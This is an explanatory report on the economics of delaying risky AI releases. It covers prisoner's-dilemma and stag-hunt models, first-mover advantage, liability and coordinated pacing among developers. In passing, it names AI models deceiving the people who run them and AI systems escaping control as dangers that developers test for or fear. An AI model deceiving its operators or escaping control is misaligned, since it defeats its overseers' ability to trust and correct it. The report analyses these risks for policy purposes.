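# Whether firms lose competitive position by delaying risky AI deployment when rivals do not

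## What it means to delay, and what a firm could lose

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Before launching a model, they test it for dangerous behavior, such as helping with cyberattacks or deceiving the people who run it. The tests don't always show whether the model is safe, and when they don't, the company can hold it back while it does more work. Its rivals don't have to do the same. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) think no leading lab would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage.

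Suppose two developers have built similar systems. Each suspects its own is unsafe and would like three more months of testing. One releases anyway. The other can now release a system it does not trust, or keep testing while its customers try the rival's product. If the released system causes a disaster, the firm that waited avoids the lawsuits. If the system turns out fine, the rival has gained three months of sales and perhaps a lasting advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of nearly this situation, in which each firm is liable for only part of the harm it might do.

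### Ways of holding back

"Delay" covers several decisions. A developer can postpone training. In November 2026, Anthropic moved pre-training (the long first stage of training) of its next model to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. A developer can also train a system and restrict how its own staff use it. UNN, in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, describes a 14-day wait at Anthropic before a new model may help to build its successors. Or the developer can refuse to sell the system, as OpenAI did in late September 2026 with a model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The mildest form is release to selected users, as when Anthropic opened the first version of its model Claude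 only to users it had approved, which Vox noted in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for "pacing", by which he means advancing capabilities slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. This is broader than any single delay.

Withholding a finished model and postponing training harm a firm in different ways, though talk of "pausing" tends to run them together. A model withheld from customers earns nothing, but it can still produce training data for the next one. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI) relays a 2024 report that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but left it unreleased and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The motive was probably the expense of running large models, not safety. A firm that postpones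 training can keep selling its existing models, and its losses come later, when the successor is late.

Rivals can see a release, but they mostly can't see training or internal use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on rivals that try to slow down together, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival, and profitable, only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. A developer that waits in good faith therefore learns little from seeing no release by its rival.

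Adopters, the companies that use AI in their own products or operations, can delay by limiting what they use it for. A bank, for example, might keep an AI agent away from customers' accounts until it trusts the agent. The OECD (2025) separates competition among adopters from competition to build the models. The distinction matters here because a late adopter can buy the technology that a late developer would have to build. The adopter will often pay less by waiting. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, published by TechCentral.ie, cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. But a late adopter still has to learn to use AI well, which its competitors have already spent time doing.

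### What there is to lose

A firm's relative position is its standing against its rivals, and it can worsen even while the firm grows. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter after a period of problems with the quality of its models.

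Market share, revenue, capability rank, valuation and staff are all measures of competitive position, and a firm can fall on one without falling on the others. Market share also depends on whether one counts usage or spending. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to many AI models, open models (which anyone can download and modify) processed more than half of the text in August 2026. Anthropic, whose models are closed, still received nearly two thirds of the spending there, TechCentral.ie reports. A developer could therefore lose much of its usage on such a platform but little revenue.

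People in the industry usually measure capability gaps between developers in months. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind them. Relative to these gaps, a six-week delay is substantial. But none of the big three American developers has held first place for long, so a firm that loses it after a delay may well have been about to lose it anyway.

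Valuation reacts fastest to a delay but is the hardest measure to interpret. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, when it announced the training delay. The valuation moved so much in those eleven days that nobody can isolate the effect of a six-week delay.

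Caution may even help a firm compete for staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became interested in the practice after those recruits explained why they had turned the competitors down. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But he also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, which is an admission that caution has hurt it on the other measures.

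How much a firm loses by delaying depends heavily on whether its rivals also wait. If no firm waits, they end up in much the same order as if all had waited, but with riskier products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* about a race to the bottom, in which all firms cut safety although all would do better if none did. A firm that waits alone bears the whole loss. If its rivals also wait (mutual abstention), they all give up some revenue, but none has to fall in rank.

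The harder case is when all the leading firms wait but an outsider, such as a foreign developer or one that declines to join an agreement, does not. The effect then depends on how long the delay is compared with the outsider's lag. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If an outsider four months behind kept up its pace, a joint delay of six weeks would use up roughly a third of the leaders' margin, and a delay of six months would use up all of it. But an outsider that advances partly by copying the leaders would slow down along with them.

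### Two games that look alike

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that examines AI safety risks through game theory, includes a scenario about whether two firms would delay a release. A manager works at a fictional company, NovaMind, whose competitor is weeks from releasing a similar system for running power grids and financial routing. The manager does best by rushing while the competitor delays, and worst by delaying while the competitor rushes. If both delay, they probably split the market with safer systems, which is the second-best outcome and acceptable to both. If both rush, they presumably split the market with less safe systems, which ranks third.

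The table below ranks these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with firm A's rank first in each cell. The numbers show only their order, so 4 does not mean twice as good as 2.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, which makes releasing a *dominant strategy*. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2, though both would have got 3 by waiting. This is also the only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Each firm would gain by breaking a promise to wait, so a promise would change the outcome only if something punished the firm that broke it.

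Now suppose that each firm fears an accident enough, or gains little enough from being first, to prefer that both wait. The 4 and the 3 change places:

| Waiting game | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too (a payoff of 4 against 3), and if A expects B to release, A does better by releasing (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both release. Both firms will wait if each has good reason to believe the other will, even without a penalty for releasing. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' model, early release by both firms is sometimes only one of several equilibria. They call that a race driven by "fear of missing out".

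In both tables, the firm that waits alone gets its worst outcome. So even solid evidence that a lone cautious developer lost customers does not establish which game the developers are in. The two games differ in whether a firm would still release if it were sure that its rival was waiting.

The rankings are open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it presents as the view of people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence. The paper argues that racing carries its own risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so it does not serve even the racer's interest. Waiting alone may also be better than the tables show if a firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own similar system is safe, which economists call free riding. And two developers who thought the danger slight might both prefer releasing together to waiting together.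 They would then face no dilemma, although the public might be worse off.

### Where a head start could come from

Which table applies depends a good deal on first-mover advantage, the extra market share a firm keeps later because it released first. Sales during the head start count only if the customers stay.

User data is the source that economists discuss most. Users' prompts, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes learning across users from learning from a single user. The first improves the product for everyone, which attracts new users. The second improves it for that one user, who loses more by leaving the longer they stay. Hagiu's example of the second is a company's customised version of ChatGPT, which improves as employees use it without improving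 the general model.

AI can also speed up AI development. Choi and colleagues argue that a lab with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version, so its lead could widen. The effect already looks large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, UNN reports. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. But a developer that withholds a model from customers while using it internally keeps most of this advantage, whereas one that postpones training gives it up.

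A company that has built its work around one supplier's model also faces switching costs, because changing suppliers means retraining people and rebuilding software. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives in 2026 and found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. That figure measures the damage from a sudden loss of service, but a customer that moves to a better model over several months faces much less disruption.

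There are good reasons to doubt that moving first gives a firm much advantage. Choi and colleagues themselves cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, who argue that data loops may be weak where learning soon saturates or where the data are not exclusive. A developer probably learns less from the ten-millionth correction than from the ten-thousandth, and a rival may be able to buy similar data. Hagiu adds that public data sets and open models give newcomers other ways to compete with an incumbent. Askell and colleagues point to research suggesting that late movers often do better, since they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market and its regulation. Their own analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they say this assumption may be false.

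Users don't seem very attached to any one AI assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, 82.4% used two or more models and 52.9% used three or more. ChatGPT was still the most widely used, at 66.7%, which the paper links to its early start. The respondents were tech-savvy, so they probably switch more readily than most people.

Usage records are more mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed three model launches on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many models through one connection. Demand for each new model jumped and then stabilised within weeks, and popular apps used several models side by side. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept heavy demand at $3 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process), even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and beat it on a coding benchmark by 72.9% to 60.4%. The launch of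 Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly reduced usage of the previous Claude, but not of OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models, which suggests that a release does not always take customers from rivals. However, the marketplace's daily revenue more than doubled during those three months of early 2025, so the launch may have attracted new customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival, without visibly reducing the rival's usage.

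Anthropic drew more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. If that is typical, a developer that misses a release could lose a lot of revenue quickly but win much of it back with its next good model. The loss would last only if something carried over from one release to the next, such as years of customisation or a growing lead in automated research.

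Each kind of evidence addresses a different part of this question. Economic models show which assumptions would make a firm lose by waiting, but not whether those assumptions are true. Experiments show how people behave when researchers set the stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, but this is little evidence of how many customers a real firm loses when it falls behind. Finished cases include real losses and recoveries, though each had many causes. The delays of 2026 involve the relevant companies but are too recent to show lasting effects. Company commitments and the law are evidence about whether firms could wait together. Data on adopters cover far more firms, but the early adopters may have been stronger to begin with.

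## When a rival's release makes waiting costly, in theory

Choi and colleagues reduce the decision to two firms and two periods. Each firm has a finished system, which it can release in period one or hold back and test. If it tests, it decides in period two whether to release. Neither firm knows whether its own system is safe, and each system has the same probability, λ, of being unsafe.

A safe system earns its owner a profit of 1 in each period when no rival is selling, and all other amounts are multiples of this profit. An unsafe system causes a disaster in the period when the firm releases it. The firm then pays a liability L, which may be much less than the damage to everyone else, and withdraws the system. A firm that fails in period one therefore earns and pays nothing in period two.

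With one period and no rival, the expected profit from a release would be

Es = (1 − λ) − λL.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and L is 2. Then Es is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, and a firm with only one chance to release would not take it. Choi and colleagues focus on cases like this, where Es is negative. If Es were positive, each firm would release at once whatever its rival did, and the two would have no common interest in waiting.

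Such a system is worth keeping because of period two, which has weight δ relative to period one, so the periods count equally when δ = 1. A firm that waits runs a test that detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe.

The last two symbols, k and ρ, describe the rivalry. Firms that sell in the same period normally split the market, so each earns ½ if its system is safe and pays L/2 if it isn't. But if one firm released first and its system proved safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep a share k of the market, between ½ and 1, when the other joins in period two. The symbol ρ measures how alike the two systems' risks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe). Developers build their models in similar ways, so ρ is probably well above 0.

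### What a head start is worth

Start with perfect testing (β = 1), so that a firm that waits always finds out whether its system is safe. The gain from moving first is then

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

The term 1 − λ is the chance that the firm's own system is safe, and 1 − λ + ρλ is the chance that the rival's is safe given that the firm's is. Both matter because a head start has value only against a rival that eventually enters the market. The last term is the extra market share.

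To get this gain, a firm must accept the expected loss from releasing early. It bears the whole loss, |Es|, if its rival waits, but only half if its rival also releases, since each firm then has half the customers. So when Ep is larger than |Es|, each firm releases regardless of what the other does, creating a race to the bottom. When Ep is smaller than |Es|/2, each waits regardless of what the other does. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release.

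With λ = 0.4, L = 2 and δ = 1 as before, and ρ set at 0.5, both systems are safe with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both are unsafe with probability 0.28. The probability that only firm A's system is safe is 0.12, and the same is true for firm B's.

If both firms wait, A earns ½ when both systems are safe and 1 when only its own is, for an expected payoff of 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. If both release immediately, each also earns 0.36 in period two, because any unsafe system is off the market by then. But each has already borne half of the expected loss of 0.2, which leaves 0.26. Neither figure depends on k, since neither firm had a head start. If only A releases, it bears the whole loss and then earns 0.48k + 0.12, while B earns 0.48(1 − k) + 0.12.

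| First mover's later share (k) | Gain from moving first (Ep) | Firm that releases alone | Firm that waits alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.072 | 0.232 | 0.288 | Both wait |
| 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.304 | 0.216 | Both wait, or both release |
| 0.95 | 0.216 | 0.376 | 0.144 | Both release |

When k is below about 0.71, a firm does better to wait whatever its rival does. At k = 0.65, for example, waiting is better than releasing both when the rival waits (0.36 versus 0.232) and when it releases (0.288 versus 0.26). Between about 0.71 and 0.92, the game is a stag hunt, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At k = 0.8, waiting is better if the rival waits (0.36 versus 0.304), and releasing is better if the rival releases (0.26 versus 0.216). Above about 0.92, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better to release whatever its rival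 does, but both would be better off if both waited. At k = 0.95, releasing is better both when the rival waits (0.376 versus 0.36) and when it releases (0.26 versus 0.144), so each firm gets 0.26 instead of the 0.36 it would get if both waited.

At k = 0.65, whether B loses position by waiting alone depends on whether position is measured by market share or expected profit. If both systems are safe, B ends up with 35% of the market. Yet B's expected profit is higher than A's, because A ran a 40% risk of having to pay 2. With perfect testing, a firm that waits alone earns less than its rival exactly when it would have done better to release too.

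When both systems turn out safe, A earns 1.65 over the two periods and B earns only 0.35. Anyone who studied only the releases that went well would conclude that B was wrong to wait, even at values of k where waiting was the right choice.

When both firms release early at k = 0.8, they are in the race driven by fear of missing out, and each ends up 0.10 worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues find that this kind of race substantially widens the range of conditions under which firms release too early. The race can happen even when the two systems' risks are unrelated.

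In this example, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma only if the first mover would keep more than 92% of the market. That seems far-fetched for chatbots, since many people use several of them. It is more plausible for a supplier whose model a bank has built into its software. A larger δ would lower this threshold.

### Letting the rival go first

In the first example, a firm has nothing to learn from its rival because a perfect test already shows whether its system is safe. In the second, the test catches only 70% of unsafe systems (β = 0.7), the two systems are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe (ρ = 1), and moving first brings only a small advantage (k = 0.6). The other values are unchanged. Each cell in the table lists A's expected profit first.

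| Identical risks | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.096, 0.096 | 0.24, 0.16 |
| **A releases** | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If B releases and A waits, A can see how B's system performs before deciding whether to enter. With probability 0.6 B's system turns out safe. A then knows that its own is safe too, enters without risk and takes 40% of the market. If B's system causes a disaster, A stays out and loses nothing. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B expects to lose 0.2 in period one and to earn 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in period two, for a total of 0.16.

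Both firms do worst if both wait, because each can then rely only on its own imperfect test. Each would earn 0.30 from safe systems but lose 0.204 from unsafe ones that pass the tests.

A therefore wants to release if B waits, and to wait if B releases. One firm releases first, and the other watches and earns 50% more. Waiting alone, the worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, now has the highest payoff in the table. The model doesn't determine which firm gets the better role, so each has a reason to hold out and hope the other releases first.

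Sometimes neither firm releases. If λ rises from 0.4 to 0.45, a firm that released alone would expect to lose 0.02, while each would make 0.046 if both waited. So both wait, although each would make 0.10 if both released. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only in terms of the firms' joint profit. The public bears any harm above L and may prefer the delay.

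*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) credits Bolton and Harris (1999) with identifying free riding among parties that can learn from one another's experiments. They also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which one party experiments more in the hope that good results will get the others to join in. Keller and Rady later studied a "bad-news" version, in which the experimenters learn from breakdowns. That version is closer to the AI case, where a period without accidents after a release is mildly reassuring, while a disaster shows conclusively that the release was dangerous.

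### Why similar systems cut both ways

The parameter ρ, which measures how closely the two systems' risks are related, has opposite effects in the two examples. In the first, a higher ρ gives the firms more reason to release early. If A's system is safe and B's resembles it, B's is probably safe too, so A should expect a competitor in period two and has more reason to win customers before then. At k = 0.95, unrelated risks (ρ = 0) would give an Ep of 0.162, and the firms could still agree to wait without any penalty for breaking the agreement. Once ρ passes about 0.35, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

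But similarity also makes B's release informative about A's system. How much this matters to A depends on how good its own test is. Take λ = 0.4, ρ = 0.5 and a test that catches 70% of unsafe systems. A clean test lowers the probability that A's system is unsafe from 40% to 17%. If B has also released and its system was safe, the probability falls to 7%. If B's system failed, it rises to 41%. With a liability of 2, selling is worthwhile only if the probability is below one in three, so A would stay out of the market if B's system failed, and it gains by waiting to find out.

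If the test catches 90% instead, a clean result followed by B's failure leaves a risk of 19%, and A would still go ahead. Since B's experience no longer changes A's decision, A has no reason to wait for it, and only the fear of arriving late affects its timing. Better testing therefore doesn't reliably slow a race. Choi and colleagues find that, under most conditions, the distortions are worst at intermediate levels of β.

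They also examine what happens as the risk rises, with L and δ both set to 1. Es is then negative only if λ is above 0.5. Suppose the first mover keeps 75% of the market. When λ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the firms may race to the bottom. Between 0.6 and about 0.73, the danger is instead that too few release, because the loss from going first has grown and each firm would rather the other bore it. Above 0.73, both wait, which also maximizes their joint profit.

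These ranges show where each distortion can occur if β and ρ also have suitable values. A race driven by fear of missing out can still occur in the middle range, because Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries by assuming that when there are two equilibria, firms settle on the one that is better for both. The probabilities of disaster above one half are this high only because the liability, L, is so low here. With a liability of 9, an immediate release would have a negative expected payoff at a risk just above 10%, though the boundaries above that point would have to be recalculated.

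### How early is too early

A two-period model can show whether firms rush, but hardly by how much. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026) instead lets each firm choose any release date. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then slowly. A developer without rivals releases once further work no longer improves quality enough to justify delaying revenue. When there are two rivals, the first to release gets a share α of the market. In the basic version, firms pay nothing for harm, so they wait only to improve the product.

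In Qi's numerical example, where α is 0.7, a developer with no rival would release after 2.40 units of time, at 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the first release comes after 0.38 units, at about 32% of that quality.

Qi concludes that both firms release at that early date, but the payoffs in the example imply that one would rush and the other would wait. A firm that expects its rival to release at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by doing the same, and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, even with only 30% of the market. Competition to be first brings the leader's release forward until its larger share is worth no more than the follower's better product, so the firm that waits has a smaller market share but earns the same profit as its rival.

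This also weakens Qi's main evidence, a cluster of releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic within two weeks in November 2025. Qi treats the cluster as a striking confirmation of simultaneous release. If the model predicts releases that are far apart, the cluster needs another explanation, such as developers getting similar chips at similar times.

Qi also finds that the first release comes earlier when there are more competitors. By the same formula, a third firm would bring it forward from 0.38 to about 0.17. But this depends on the first mover keeping 70% however many firms split the rest, so that only the followers' shares shrink as firms are added. If the leader's share were a fixed multiple of each follower's, the number of firms would not affect the date.

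### Disasters that hit the firm that waited

In all of these calculations, a firm that doesn't release its AI system avoids the harm from a disaster. That is reasonable for a lawsuit over bad medical advice, but it fits poorly for an AI system that escapes control, because the cautious firm would suffer along with everyone else.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that case for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. With probability π the system does what its makers intend and is worth V. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D. The leader pays I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value:

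Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. If π is 0.6, I is 0.3 and the follower gets nothing, a player would deploy whenever V exceeds 0.5. But if D is 2, deploying is profitable in itself only when V exceeds 1.83. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Doubling D to 4 raises the upper limit to 3.17 but leaves the lower one at 0.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without making deployment less likely.

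The result depends on the assumption, in both lines, that somebody deploys. If the rival would hold back, waiting avoids the disaster and D affects the choice again. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, a player should take its rival's deployment for granted. He contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at the choice before the race starts and find that mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from the disaster is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms keep adjusting their speed and respond to each other, also finds that a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closer to Tan in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The main question is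 therefore whether a firm's restraint can influence its rival's.

In Tan's model, a safety-minded developer has a further incentive to release first if it believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, because the disaster term then no longer cancels. With D = 2, believing that its system is ten percentage points safer adds 0.2 to the case for going first. Both developers can believe this at once, though at least one of them must be wrong.

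### Changing the assumptions

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real developers differ from one another, unlike the two firms in their model, and this could matter a great deal. In the first example, at k = 0.8, both firms wait if each trusts the other. But if B had so few assets that it could never pay more than 1, an immediate release would have a positive expected profit for B. B would then release whatever A did, and A's best reply would be to release too. Any cap on B's liability below 1.5 would have the same effect. At k = 0.65, A would still wait. Differences in speed can ease the pressure to release early. In Qi's model, a slower firm that has lost the race to be first has no reason to hurry, so it releases when it would have without a rival.

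The result also depends on the assumption that each firm bears only half of L when both release. This makes sense if harm grows with the number of customers, but less sense for a model that helps one attacker once. If each firm instead bore the full loss of 2 whenever its release was unsafe, releasing together would give each a payoff of −0.14 in the first example, and waiting would be the better reply to a rival's release at all three values of k. At k = 0.95, one firm would release early instead of two, and at the lower values neither would.

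The examples give both periods equal weight, but a developer might wait six weeks in a market that lasts for years. Suppose period one is a tenth as long as period two, so that δ is 10, and the shorter test still shows whether the system is safe. If harm builds up with use, L remains 2, and the firms race once the first mover can keep about 54% of the market. But if the harm is a single disaster that does the same damage however briefly the system was on sale, L becomes 20 in units of the shorter period's profit. Es is then −7.4, Ep can't exceed 2.4, and both firms wait at any k. A shorter head start would probably also win a smaller k. So the length of a delay doesn't by itself determine how much a firm loses by waiting, and the kind of danger it is testing for may matter more.

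Price competition makes a head start less valuable. In the main model, rivals divide the market without cutting prices. An appendix lets profit per customer fall whenever both firms are selling, which weakens every incentive to release early. If profit per customer falls by 20% in the first example, the prisoner's dilemma at k = 0.95 becomes a stag hunt, and at k = 0.8 both firms wait. But when testing is imperfect, price competition can make races to the bottom more common, because it weakens the firms' joint interest in early release faster than each firm's interest in beating the other. Some early releases that would have benefited both firms without price competition then hurt both.

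In the model, a firm can also withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. A developer can do that with a system that runs on its own servers, but not with one that people have already downloaded. If an unsafe system kept causing harm in period two and its owner kept paying for it, a firm that released alone in the first example would lose at least another 0.68. That is more than it could earn at any k, so both firms would wait. This reason to wait disappears if nobody can make the owner pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites a related result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning about harms through use can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible.

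Choi and colleagues assume that every unsafe system is exposed within one period. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose model has a single developer, do not. In their model, the harm visible in the short run can be larger or smaller than the lasting harm, and some doubt remains even after testing. This would be true of slow political or psychological effects. Free riding is then worth less, because a rival's launch without visible harm is only weak evidence of safety. In the second example, if the watching firm learned nothing from its rival in time, it would have to rely on its own test, and its expected profit would fall from 0.24 to about 0.14.

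Finally, a developer can release a system to selected users first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of learning about risks before wider deployment. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study a lab that gives a model to defenders before attackers can use it. They choose the length of this window by weighing the protection it gives against the loss from delaying general release. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, weighs a similar trade-off and finds that withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be the best choice. A long window would hurt a developer more if it had a rival. In Qi's extension to staged release, a firm limits access for less time when the first-mover advantage is larger, because every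 week of limited access loses customers it might have kept.

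## Whether firms that all hold back stay level, in theory

In the analysis so far, each firm has one finished system and decides only when to sell it. Developers also decide how fast to build the next one, and can change speed when they see a rival speed up or slow down. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model that decision in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety, the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment while the more capable firm is above the safety level, but not otherwise, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The follower's capability does not affect this risk. Pacing means staying exactly at the safety level by advancing at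 speed g.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − bB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. The model assumes that α is larger than b, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.

For the rival, A and B change places. Dividing one firm's profit by the other's gives

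exp(αA − bB) / exp(αB − bA) = exp((α + b)(A − B)).

The ratio depends only on the gap between the two capabilities, so two firms that start level and slow down equally stay level, however much they slow down. But their profits grow more slowly. When the firms are level, profit grows at the rate α − b if both race and at g(α − b) if both pace. With α = 2, b = 1 and g = ½, pacing halves the growth rate.

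With the same values, even a small gap of 0.1 gives the firm ahead exp(0.3) times its rival's profit, or about 35% more. A firm that races while its rival paces opens that gap in 0.2 units of time.

This sensitivity comes from the exponential formula, under which a given gap is always worth the same percentage. If customers stopped noticing improvements beyond some point, a gap would matter less as AI got better. The model also treats development as free, so a firm saves no money by slowing down, and the model therefore overstates the cost of restraint.

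### When restraint can last

A firm that slows from 1 to g gives up some growth and avoids some risk. The actual disaster rate may rise as the leader gets further above the safety level, so h is the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive.

If both firms slow down together, each loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)b of damage from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − b). If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it avoids none of that damage, so its net loss is (1 − g)α. These two net losses divide the possible values of h into three regions.

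| Disaster rate h | With α = 2, b = 1, g = ½ | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − b) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In the lowest region, the firms have no dilemma because each earns more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the risk.

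The middle region exists because a rival's progress is harmful, and its width is (1 − g)b. A larger b lowers the bottom cutoff, since firms that mostly take profits from each other gain little by racing together. Fierce competition can therefore make a joint slowdown more attractive, but not a lone one, because the top cutoff doesn't depend on b.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works through a case with h = 0.9, in the middle region, and a discount rate of 3 on future profits. For two level firms at the safety level, pacing forever is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 0.345. Both firms would do about 16% better if they both paced than if they both raced, yet each would race if it expected the other to. This is the same stag hunt as before, except that the firms can now observe and respond to each other.

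The firms also have to start close enough to the safety level. If they are already far above it, even firms that are level with each other race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster in the meantime. An agreement to slow down therefore becomes harder to reach the further firms are above the safety level.

### What a leader gives up

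Now suppose, in the same case, that the leader has a capability of 0.2, equal to the safety level, and the follower has 0.1. The follower can race without adding risk until it catches up, and in the paper's pacing equilibrium it races. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has to race as well, so its slowdown has provided only a short period of safety. The leader's profit is flat while the follower catches up, because the two firms' progress cancels out. This catch-up period is worth 0.1504 per unit of the leader's initial profit. Racing from the tie adds 0.1892 after discounting, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the start would be worth 0.3448, so a leader whose rival always races will race too.

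If both firms pace once they are level, the leader's total expected profit is 0.370 times the follower's initial profit, and slowing down pays. The table uses the paper's formulas to express both firms' expected profits in this unit.

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.465 | 0.345 |
| Leader paces until caught, then both race | 0.458 | 0.428 |
| Leader paces until caught, then both pace | 0.499 | 0.469 |
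| Both pace from the start and the gap remains | 0.540 | 0.400 |

Mutual restraint of this kind protects the relative position of equal firms but not that of a leader. Even when it succeeds, the leader's expected profit is only 7% higher than under racing, while the follower's is 36% higher, so the leader's advantage in expected profit shrinks from 35% to 6%. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader loses less than 2% of its expected profit but its whole lead. A leader interested only in profit would accept this, but one that cares about being first, perhaps because its valuation or recruiting depends on it, might not.

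The leader would prefer the arrangement in the last row, in which both firms advance at the same slow speed and the gap stays the same. The follower would rather catch up, but it would still earn more under this arrangement than in a race. The leader could keep the follower from speeding up by threatening to resume racing, and the threat is believable in the middle region, where racing is stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses such threats only for firms that start level. Unequal firms would first have to agree on whether pacing means equal speed or equal capability.

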